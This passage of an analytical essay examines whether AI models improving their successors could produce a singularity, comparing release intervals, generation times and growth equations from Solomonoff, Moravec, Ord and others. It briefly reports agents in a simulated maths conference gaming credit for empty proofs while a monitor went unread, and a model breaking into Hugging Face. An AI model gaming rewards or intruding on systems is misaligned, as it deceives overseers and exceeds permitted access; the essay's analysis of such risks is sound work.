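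Separating new models from updates would be more useful. Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Later training shapes how it behaves and can add skills. A developer can therefore release a "new" model either by pretraining one from scratch or by giving an old one more later-stage training, and companies seldom disclose which they have done.

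Some releases are clearly updates. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 28 May 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant so that its answers were easier to read and had fewer bullet points. Claude Opus 5 was probably more than an update. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists its "model dependencies" as "Not applicable", which suggests that Opus 5 was not a modified version of a model already on the market, though it could still share a base with an unreleased one. Its training data may also have been quite recent. The standing instructions for Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, describe events of 12 June 2026 as later than that data, and Anthropic seems to have launched the model only six weeks after those events. But a developer can add recent data without training a new model from scratch.

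Names can also mislead by making one model look like two. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. In an announcement that 9to5Mac quotes, OpenAI explained that the number in a name like GPT-5.6 identifies the model's generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna identify levels of capability that advance "on their own cadence". By this definition, a generation lasted two months, the time between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

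OpenAI's 2026 releases were about as frequent as Anthropic's. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, according to Brave New Coin, and GPT-5.5 followed seven weeks later, on the day of a press briefing that Quartz (2026) covered. OpenAI's developer changelog dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September and describes it as cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, so a new release can offer roughly the same ability at a lower price. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the next version to 17 November, seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol.

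Governments also affect release dates. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model only as a limited preview while it worked with the US government on a process for approving releases. A forum notice, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, dated the general release 9 July. This was eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, and some of that wait was unrelated to how fast a model can be built.

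The most dramatic figures come from combining several developers' releases. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the leading models from seven companies and found an average of 38 days between releases in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Seven companies that each release a model every 98 days would together average one every 14 days. Segreto also counts 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though the gap was closer to 33, from June 2020 to March 2023.

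### The time round the loop

The word "generation" covers three quite different lengths of time. The one that matters for runaway progress is one round of the feedback loop.

| Meaning of "generation" | For people | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Time from parent to child | About 27 years | No close equivalent, since a developer can copy a finished model almost at once |
| Release interval | None | About six weeks at Anthropic in the year to November 2026 |
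| Time round a feedback loop | From one discovery to another that builds on it, often months or a few years | Unknown, and possibly longer or shorter than the release interval |

The loop can be much longer than the release interval. Suppose a company takes a year to build each model and starts a new one every two months, so that once the first is out, another follows every two months. Work on the model released this December began last December, before the five models in between came out. Those five could help only with the later stages, so the full benefit of each model takes longer than two months to reach its successors.

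A model generation can also be shorter than the time between releases, because developers use their models before releasing them. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, while still being tested, helped its engineers move software between systems in ways that would otherwise have been infeasible. A company could develop several generations privately, using each to help build the next, and then release a single product.

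A dispute in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly one model can contribute to another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training on its outputs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that experts noted Fable 5 had been publicly available for only a few weeks. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, said this was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. This is one expert's judgement about one way of using a model, and a developer working on its own system would have fewer obstacles, but it suggests that building one model with another's help takes months rather than the minutes in Hendrycks's scenario.

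### Bacteria, mice and teachers

Short generations alone are not enough for rapid technological progress, as bacteria show. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes in ideal conditions, which would allow more than half a million generations in twenty years. The biologist Richard Lenski started growing twelve populations of it in 1988, and they have since passed 75,000 generations. In the best-known result, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after about 31,000 generations. At 27 years each, 31,000 human generations would take more than 800,000 years.

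Mice are a closer case, since they have brains and look after their young. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* gives their generation time as two months to two years. At two months per generation, mice go through 120 generations in twenty years, three times as many as an AI developer that takes six months per model generation. Mice still have no technology, because they can pass on their genes but very little of what they learn.

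People can pass on what they learn without waiting for a new generation to be born. A researcher can read a paper in the morning and start improving on it in the afternoon. Hendrycks himself says that ideas can evolve much faster than genes. His example is the web browser, which went from the simple programs of the early 1990s to Google Chrome within a few decades, with small fixes arriving every week. Many of the people who built the first browsers were still working when Chrome appeared in 2008.

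AI research is another example. The current boom in neural networks began around 2012, about half a human generation ago, and people did nearly all of the work for most of that time. If progress had to wait for each generation of researchers to raise and train the next, the field would still be on its first generation.

The popular argument is therefore unfair to people, because it compares the time they take to reproduce with the time developers take to improve a design. If one human discovery leads to the next in about a year, and a model helps to produce a better one in six months, the model cycle is twice as fast. The ratio of forty to one comes from using the twenty-year figure instead. The third premise in the reconstruction at the start, that machines cut the time for each round of improvement from decades to months, is wrong about the "decades".

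### Copying against education

The twenty years do matter when a country or company wants more researchers. It can hire people away from other work, but it has to wait for students to grow up to raise the total number of trained people. A developer with spare computers can double its machine researchers in an afternoon. Alexander argues that growth stopped accelerating because rich societies had no reliable way to turn money into more inventors.

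Copying also preserves what each model generation has learned, since every copy starts work with all of it. When an experienced scientist retires, colleagues lose whatever the scientist never wrote down or taught, and a student needs years to learn even what is in textbooks.

A thousand copies of one model are less varied than a thousand people. Hendrycks argues elsewhere in his paper that varied groups make better decisions than individuals, and mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If 101 people each judge a question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of a model are each right just as often but always give the same answer, the majority will still be right only 60% of the time. Real copies fall between these cases, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and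 developers can give copies different instructions. They may still share a blind spot that a mixed group of people would notice.

Models also differ from people in how they learn after training. An article from the University of Sydney, written in reply to Altman's claim that the singularity had arrived, points out that a released model's internal settings are fixed. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing from the break-in. Its developer can train a later model on a record of the episode, but that has to wait for the next round of training, whereas a person would have learned from it that day.

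Training a model further can also damage what it already knows. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains that a neural network trained on one task and then on another often loses its ability at the first, because the second round of training changes the same settings without regard to the old task. Developers can prevent this by mixing old examples into the new training, but Erden calls that impractical in the long run because the store of old examples keeps growing. This is a serious objection for a robot that must learn something new every day. It matters less for a company that keeps its data and can afford to retrain every few months, though the retraining then adds to the length of each model generation.

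Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, thinks that the way people learn explains much of their value. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agreed, but pointed out that an employer doesn't have to build a training system for every small part of a human worker's job. Education takes twenty years, but it produces someone who can learn the peculiarities of a new laboratory without such a system, whereas copying a model reproduces only the skills it already has.

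### Forty rounds in twenty years

If a model generation takes six months, forty fit into twenty years. If each one doubles some ability, that ability grows by a factor of 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. This calculation makes the comparison striking, but the result depends at least as much on the doubling as on the six months.

| Improvement per round | Total after 40 rounds of six months | Total after 80 rounds of three months |
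|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 45 times | 2,000 times |
| 50% | 11 million times | 120 trillion times |
| 100% | 1.1 trillion times | 1.2 × 10^24 times |

Both columns cover twenty years. If each round brings a 1% improvement, halving the time per round makes little difference, and the total improvement is still small. Eighty rounds at 10% bring less improvement than forty rounds at 50%. Predicting how much something will improve therefore requires knowing the improvement per round as well as the number of rounds.

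The gain per round is also hard to measure. Rojas reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. The model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. The score improved modestly, but a customer who cares about the cost of a given result could say the model's value more than tripled. Neither figure measures how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is at building its successor, which is the only gain that counts in the feedback loop.

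The formula for a constant interval shows that its length can't produce a singularity. If each round adds a fraction a and takes T years, then after t years the quantity has grown by a factor of

(1 + a)^(t/T)

This is exponential growth at a continuous rate of ln(1 + a)/T a year. Halving T doubles the rate, but the quantity is still finite on every date.

Doubling every twenty years is growth of about 3.5% a year, an ordinary rate for an economy. Doubling every six months is growth of 300% a year. If each of Hendrycks's fastest generations, a minute long, brought a full doubling, the quantity would be multiplied in one year by a number with about 158,000 digits. Nothing physical could grow that much, since the number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits. The result is still finite, however, and could reach infinity on a definite date only if the interval between rounds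 kept shrinking or the gain per round kept rising.

Even with generous assumptions, the comparison of generations supports only a faster exponential. That could still be the kind of growth that Christiano expected most people to call a singularity, though they could not put a date on it. Whether the rounds would keep yielding improvements at the same rate is a separate question.

### Institutions at human speed

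Anthropic released all the Claude models in the table in less than four years, the length of an American undergraduate degree. A university that redesigned its courses in 2023 to suit that year's models has not yet graduated any students who took the whole new programme, and the models are now three or four series ahead. Courts, regulators and professions have the same difficulty, because they depend on people who trained years ago and on rules that took years to agree.

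The mismatch can also appear within a single afternoon. In Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents noticed the cheating and reported it, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick. The organisers had set up a monitor and a way to raise concerns, but neither helped because no person looked in time. They read the complaints only after the contest was over.

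Officials can act within days rather than decades when they already have the legal power and know what they want to stop. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls. According to the statement that Willison quotes, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and access resumed the next day. Writing new rules takes longer. When GPT-5.6 appeared later that month, Constellation Research described the launch process for leading models as a work in progress.

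Stopping a release also may not stop the feedback loop. A company that can't sell a model may still be able to use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. The interval between releases would then get longer while work on the successor continued, and people outside the company would know even less about how long a round takes.

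## When shorter generations make a curve vertical

Suppose that AI researchers need two years to design a computer twice as fast as the one they run on. Once they move to the new computer they work twice as fast, so they finish the next design in one year. The rounds after that take six months, three months and six weeks. Each round uses up half of the time that is left, so all of them fit into four years, however many there are:

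2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

Speed doubles in every round, and infinitely many rounds finish inside the four years, so the curve of speed against time becomes vertical as the four years end. If every round took two years, the curve would never become vertical.

Yudkowsky put this argument to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, in 1996. Computing power was doubling every two years. He reasoned that once machines did the research, it would double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the machines experience them, which would pass sooner on faster machines. Computing power would therefore go to infinity four years after machine researchers matched human ones. Hanson (1996), the economist who later described the growth modes, replied on the list that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had given no detailed reason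 to think a doubling would always take two subjective years.

A day later, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, in *Sites*, another message to the list. The essay spread the series more widely. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) reports that Yudkowsky has since marked it obsolete and no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends. Chalmers, a philosopher, called the shrinking series a "speed explosion" and separated it from Good's intelligence explosion, because either could happen without the other. He also imagined the two together, with each machine twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After ten rounds the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent, with a day and a half left before the series ended. After thirty rounds just over a tenth of a second would be left, and the machines would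 have half of that to design and build their next computer. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out an infinite series, but he thought the process might still push speed and intelligence to their physical limits.

### Solomonoff's research community

Chalmers traced the speed explosion to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), although the equations in that paper describe a growing number of researchers. They assume that the price of computing halves every four years.

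Let c be the size of the research community, measured in multiples of the human community of computer scientists, and let x be the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

c′ = Rx

x′/x = kc

The constant R is the yearly budget, scaled so that at R = 1 a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. The first equation describes how spending adds machine researchers, and the second makes the growth rate of computing per dollar proportional to the size of the community. Setting k to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, makes x double every four years when people do all the work.

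The two equations combine into one:

c′ = R + k(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the c² term dominates, so the community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. This is hyperbolic growth. Solomonoff gave the number of years until c becomes infinite for three budgets. Solving the equation exactly puts each infinity about a tenth of a year earlier.

| Yearly budget R | Solomonoff's date (years) | Exact solution (years) |
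|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

A budget a hundred times smaller delays the singularity by only 17 years because human researchers keep cutting the price of computing. In 21 years they would make it about forty times cheaper on their own, so even a budget that buys almost nothing at first would eventually buy a good deal.

To put dollar figures on the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost a hundred billion dollars then, but only a hundred million after forty years of halving prices. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, which makes the community infinite in eleven years. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but that a community a hundred times the size of the human one seemed very likely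 within that time. In his equations, the community reaches that size only about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

He expected the equations to break down near the infinity. He was least confident in the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. His equations also assume no delays. Spending money immediately produces a working researcher, whose discoveries immediately make the next machine cheaper.

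### Moravec's equations and Kurzweil's objection

The roboticist Hans Moravec stripped the idea down further. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. People working alone add to knowledge at a steady pace, and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Computers working alone add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, and speed becomes infinite on a finite date. He considered a mixture the most realistic case:

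W′ = 1 + V

Here people keep working at their old pace and computers gradually overtake them. With t = 0 as the date of the singularity, the solution is

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

For most of its history, this curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Assuming people alone would double computer speed every two years, the speed in Moravec's model is only 3% above that trend ten years before the singularity. It is twice the trend two years before and 35 times the trend one month before.

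Moravec thought V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its value. He tried weaker rules and was surprised by how weak a rule could still produce a singularity. Growth is exponential and stays finite if speed equals knowledge, but a speed equal to the square of knowledge is enough for a singularity. Speed could grow that way if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge, since total computing power is the product of the two.

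Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact boundary between finite growth and a singularity. He used the equation X′ = gX^φ and found that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. If X starts out growing at 10% a year, it becomes infinite after ten years when φ is 2, after a hundred years when φ is 1.1 and after a thousand when φ is 1.01. The singularity comes later as φ falls towards 1, and disappears only when φ reaches 1. He also worked out the pair of equations that Sandberg later quoted, in which the growth rate rises with a logarithm and the curve stays finite unless the logarithm is squared.

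Moravec had been discussing these equations with Vinge and Kurzweil. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), reports that Kurzweil preferred the logarithmic version because it avoids the infinity. Kurzweil objected that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

Kurzweil's double exponential also reaches values that are impossible in a finite world, but later. A quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year on that curve passes the number of atoms in the observable universe after about 52 years.

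### How long the climb takes

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, replaces these separate equations with a general one, A′ = f(A), where A measures the capability of AI systems and f can be any rule that turns present capability into a rate of improvement. To find out whether such a curve reaches infinity, he adds up the time it spends at each height. A walker's time over a short stretch of road is the length of the stretch divided by the walker's speed. In the same way, the time in which A rises by a tiny amount dA is dA/f(A). The whole climb from the starting value A₀ therefore takes

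t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, the curve has a singularity at t*; if it is infinite, the curve keeps rising for ever but is finite on every date. The rule f must also stay above zero all the way up, or growth would stall. The dates recomputed above for Solomonoff's model come from an integral of this kind. Mathematicians have long used the test for other equations. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) also applies it to AI and calls it an Osgood condition.

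The table shows how long each successive doubling takes under four rules, for a quantity that starts at 2. Times are in years, and logarithms are natural.

| Rule | 1st doubling | 2nd | 10th | 100th | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ = A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| A′ = A log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.095 | 0.010 | infinite |
| A′ = A(log A)² | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.013 | 0.00014 | 1.44 |
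| A′ = A² | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0005 | 4 × 10^−31 | 0.5 |

Under A′ = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so the curve overtakes every exponential. Each doubling is also quicker than the one before. But the first N doublings take ln(N + 1) years, which is about 6.9 years for a thousand doublings and 13.8 for a million. This total grows without limit as N increases, so infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite time, and the curve never reaches infinity.

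Economists' models of AI research usually keep the form X′ = gX^φ, which cannot produce such a curve between the exponential and the hyperbola. Ord thinks that A log A growth could plausibly arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to log A. He admits that this would require narrow conditions, which the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas could easily upset.

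Whether the total is finite depends on how improvement behaves over the whole range of capability. If the rate of improvement equals A² until capability, A, reaches a billion, and a billion times A from then on, capability follows a perfect hyperbola up to a billion and an exponential afterwards. Observers on the lower part of the curve could not tell whether the hyperbola would continue. Ord counts improvement that grows more than proportionally with capability as evidence for an explosion, but only limited evidence, since stronger growth in one range can make up for weak growth in another.

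### Rounds instead of a smooth curve

All of these equations let an improvement feed back into research at every instant, but real developers have to train, test and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord illustrates the difference with the howl of a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps that long. Most listeners don't notice such short steps, and a smooth curve describes them well, but the steps in AI development may last months or years.

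Ord also models progress in separate rounds. In each round, capability rises from A to A + f(A) and then stays there until the next round ends. With the rule f(A) = A² and a start at 1, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is still very fast, roughly a double exponential. The smooth version of the same rule is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. With rounds one unit long, capability has only reached 2 by then.

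For the curve to reach infinity in a finite period, progress has to compound infinitely many times, so the rounds have to shrink. If the rounds have a fixed length, only a finite number fit before any given date. A finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total, even if each gain is bigger than the last.

Ord's central theorem gives the exact requirement. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain in capability from that round. Capability becomes infinite on a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

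T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Ord calls the requirement on times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes split a journey into infinitely many stages. He calls the requirement on gains boundlessness. If the times add up to a finite total, every round is over by a definite date. If the gains also add up to infinity, capability has passed every finite level by that date. Both conditions must hold for the curve to become vertical.

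How fast must the rounds shrink? Moravec had already worked on this for machines that speed up their own design. If the nth machine is n times as fast as the first, its round takes 1/n as long, and the times

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

add up to infinity, although very slowly. If the nth machine is n² times as fast, all the rounds together take only about 1.64 times as long as the first. Speed therefore doesn't have to double every time, as it does in Yudkowsky's series, and a two-year first round would lead to infinity in about 3.3 years.

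A slight difference in how quickly generations shorten can determine whether infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord compares generation times of 1/n with generation times of 1/n^1.01. If the first generation lasts six months in both cases, a million generations take about 7.2 years on the 1/n schedule and 6.7 years on the other, and generations by then last around fifteen seconds. Yet the 1/n^1.01 schedule completes infinitely many generations in about fifty years, while the total time on the 1/n schedule grows without limit.

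He then assigns much larger gains to the 1/n schedule, which doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Each round multiplies capability, A, by 2^A, so it goes from 1 to 2 to 8 to 2,048. The fourth round ends after twelve and a half months, with capability at a number 620 digits long. On the 1/n^1.01 schedule, the nth round adds 1/n, and a million rounds add about 14. Only the second curve has a singularity, but people living through them would be far more worried by the first. Ord's theorem classifies curves by whether they reach infinity in finite time, which can have very little to do with how much changes in the next few years.

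### Why doubling times mislead

A falling doubling time shows that growth is super-exponential. A doubling time heading for zero does not necessarily mean that a singularity is approaching, because doubling time depends on both how long a round lasts and how much it achieves. A round that quadruples capability in two months has the same one-month doubling time as a round that doubles it in one month.

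If every round of the earlier sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 lasts six months, the average doubling time within each round is 6 months, then 3.8, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.55. It keeps halving almost exactly with each later round, so a chart of it would look like Yudkowsky's series at the start of this discussion. In his series, however, each round contains a single doubling, so halving the doubling time also halves the length of the round. Here each round contains about twice as many doublings as the one before, each taking about half as long, and the round still lasts six months. The doubling time therefore approaches zero, but the curve is finite on every date.

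Rising growth rates are just as inconclusive. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually exceeds every exponential but never becomes infinite. Forecasters who fit only exponentials and hyperbolas would probably choose a hyperbola and publish a date for the measure to become infinite.

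Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

### A floor under the generation time

Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before. The rounds take 6, 4.8, 3.84 and 3.07 months, and so on. For a series that shrinks by a fixed fraction, the total is the first term divided by that fraction:

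6/0.2 = 30 months

As long as the gains don't dwindle too fast, capability becomes infinite at month 30, whether each round improves it by 50% or by 1%. With gains of 1%, though, capability would be only 2.7 times its starting level after a hundred rounds, with less than a fiftieth of a second left before that date.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first eight rounds together take 25 months, the ninth takes almost exactly a month, and every later round takes a month. The table shows capability, starting from 1, if each completed round raises it by 50%.

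| Month | Every round lasts six months | Rounds shrink to a floor of one month | Rounds shrink without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 5.1 | 17 | 17 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 195 | infinite |
| 36 | 11 | 2,200 | no meaningful value |
| 42 | 17 | 25,000 | no meaningful value |

The floor makes no difference for the first two years, so no measurement of progress during that time could reveal it. After month 25, growth becomes exponential, with capability rising 130-fold a year, compared with 2.25-fold a year at the original pace. This assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would eventually rise in a steep straight line.

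In practice, the height of the floor on generation times probably matters more than its existence, because it determines how fast the final exponential grows. With the same 50% gains, capability would grow about fivefold a year with a floor of three months, and more than a billionfold a year with a floor of one week. Ord expects some floor because he thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He also acknowledges that his theorem is about infinite series, and that clean distinctions between such series don't always hold in a finite world.

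### A fixed delay

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result without separate rounds. It starts from an economic model in which AI systems do all the research on their own software. The model's behaviour depends on the returns ratio, r = λ/β, where λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds progress and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. When r is above 1 and improvements take effect at once, software quality A reaches infinity on a finite date. For illustration, the paper sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r = 1.386, and starts from a rate of progress equivalent to a doubling every four and a half months. A then reaches infinity after about 17 months.

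Li and colleagues next suppose that an improvement joins the research effort only after a deployment delay, D. The amount of research at time t then depends on how good the software was at time t − D:

A′(t) = cA(t)^(1 − β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

Here c and k are constants. The equation is simpler when written in terms of B = A^β. The rate of change of B is then a constant times B(t − D)^r, so it depends only on the value of B one delay earlier.

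The proof that this curve stays finite takes one delay at a time. With a delay of three months, progress over the first three months depends only on software that existed at the start. That software has finite quality, so B can gain only a finite amount. Progress over the next three months depends on software from the first three, whose quality is also finite, and so on. Any date is a finite number of delays away, so B is finite on every date. The argument works for every r and every fixed delay above zero, even one second. It also works in a version of the model in which improvements arrive at random.

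Without a delay, capability in the model becomes infinite in month 17. With a three-month delay, it reaches only about ten times its starting level by then, assuming the software in use had been at that level for the previous three months. Growth after that is still very fast. In the long run the logarithm of A is multiplied by r once per delay, so with r = 1.386 and D = 3 months the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had become a thousand times better, it would be about a million times better 6.4 months later, and about a trillion times better 6.4 months after that. This is a double exponential, which Kurzweil preferred for other reasons.

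For this value of r, the logarithm takes about 2.1 times the delay to double, so cutting the deployment delay from three months to one would cut the doubling time from 6.4 months to 2.1. Extra computing would not change this long-run pace, because it does not depend on the constants c and k.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) found a similar limit with a different model. Burtsev tracked the extra progress from one small improvement through successive development cycles. He compared the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If this number is above 1, the extra progress grows from cycle to cycle. More computers and researchers speed up the growth at first, but its rate can never exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of the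 cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the extra progress can at best double every six months, whatever the budget.

Neither result proves that AI progress must stay finite. Li and colleagues' theorem requires a fixed delay, and they point out that it does not cover a system with an additional feedback channel that works instantly. Ord shows that an equation with a delay can still reach infinity if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough. The delay shrinks this way in Yudkowsky's series, where each machine shortens the wait for the next. The delay theorem and the halving series are therefore consistent, and the disagreement is about whether developers could keep shortening the wait indefinitely.

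### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines the floor on generation time with a ceiling on capability to describe what an intelligence explosion might look like. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. Then AI systems take over more of the work, generations get shorter, and the growth rate climbs. Growth in this period is super-exponential, and a hyperbola might fit it well. Once research is fully automated and generations can't get any shorter, the growth rate stops rising and growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at the start. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches its ceiling, so the steep exponential is the lower part of an S-curve.

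The example with a one-month floor goes through all of these phases except the last. Its rounds get shorter for about 25 months, and a forecaster who fitted a curve to that period would have good reason to predict a singularity at month 30. On a logarithmic chart, the curve would bend upward until month 25 and then continue as a straight line. Von Foerster's population curve fitted well for as long as the growth rate could keep rising, then failed in much the same way.

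Ord considers this sequence plausible but not certain. It depends on every round multiplying capability by about the same factor until the ceiling is near. If improvements became harder to find early on, growth could slow before the generation time reached its floor, and there might be no fast exponential.

He also warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if it never became infinite. Suppose AI only made research ten times faster, so that each year brought ten years of progress at the human pace. An exponential curve would stay exponential, but a doubling time of one year would shrink to just over a month. Ord thinks AI capabilities might then speed up more than safety research does, and society would have little chance to learn from one generation of systems before the next appeared. The gap between competitors could also widen, since a company three months behind the leader would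 be missing as much progress as human researchers make in two and a half years.

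## Whether each round of improvement keeps paying off

Ord's phases depend on the fourth premise of the popular argument, that the rounds of improvement keep producing worthwhile gains. One reason to doubt this is that researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so each new one takes more work than the last. But when machines do the research, each improvement also makes them better or cheaper researchers. Progress speeds up if this effect outweighs the extra difficulty, and fades if it doesn't.

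### From research effort to progress

Economists describe the relationship with an idea production function, which gives the rate of progress that a certain amount of research produces. Most writers on AI use a version that goes back to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

A′/A = cE^λ/A^β

A is the quality of the technology, A′/A is its growth rate, E is research effort and c is a constant.

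The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some researchers try the same idea or wait for each other's results, so economists usually expect a lower value. At λ = 0.75, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 68%.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, if the research team stays the same size, the technology's growth rate halves every time its quality doubles. At β = 0, the same team could produce exponential growth forever.

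While people do the research, E depends on how many of them there are. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what happens when AI systems do all of it. (Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI.) If better software halves the computing needed to run one AI researcher, the same computers can run two. Effort then rises in proportion to quality, so E = kA for some constant k, and

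A′/A = ck^λ × A^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. When they are equal, growth is exponential, and when β is larger, the growth rate falls. The growth rate therefore rises only when the returns ratio, r = λ/β, exceeds 1. This is the equation X′ = gX^φ again, with φ equal to 1 + λ − β, so if r is above 1 and nothing delays the feedback, the software level also reaches infinity on a finite date.

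Some improvements make AI systems more capable rather than cheaper. Chan and colleagues assume that these improvements also raise research effort in proportion, but call that assumption potentially questionable.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a version without exponents in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers. The table compares a case where the number of papers needed triples with each doubling with one where it rises by half.

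| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if they triple | Months | Papers needed if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |
| All | | | infinite | | 8 |

Ideas get harder to find whether each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last or only one and a half times as many. But the doublings come faster only if the work each one needs grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time. In the long run, r, the number of doublings gained each time cumulative research doubles, is 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

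Progress can still be very fast for a year when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that software takes a month to double when AI systems first take over all the research. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. All five doublings together improve software about thirtyfold in ten months. At r = 3, the three doublings after the first take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

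### What Bloom and colleagues found

The standard evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the pace of improvement in fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine with the research effort behind it. Effort rose many times over while the pace held steady or fell. By the 2010s, keeping Moore's law going took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

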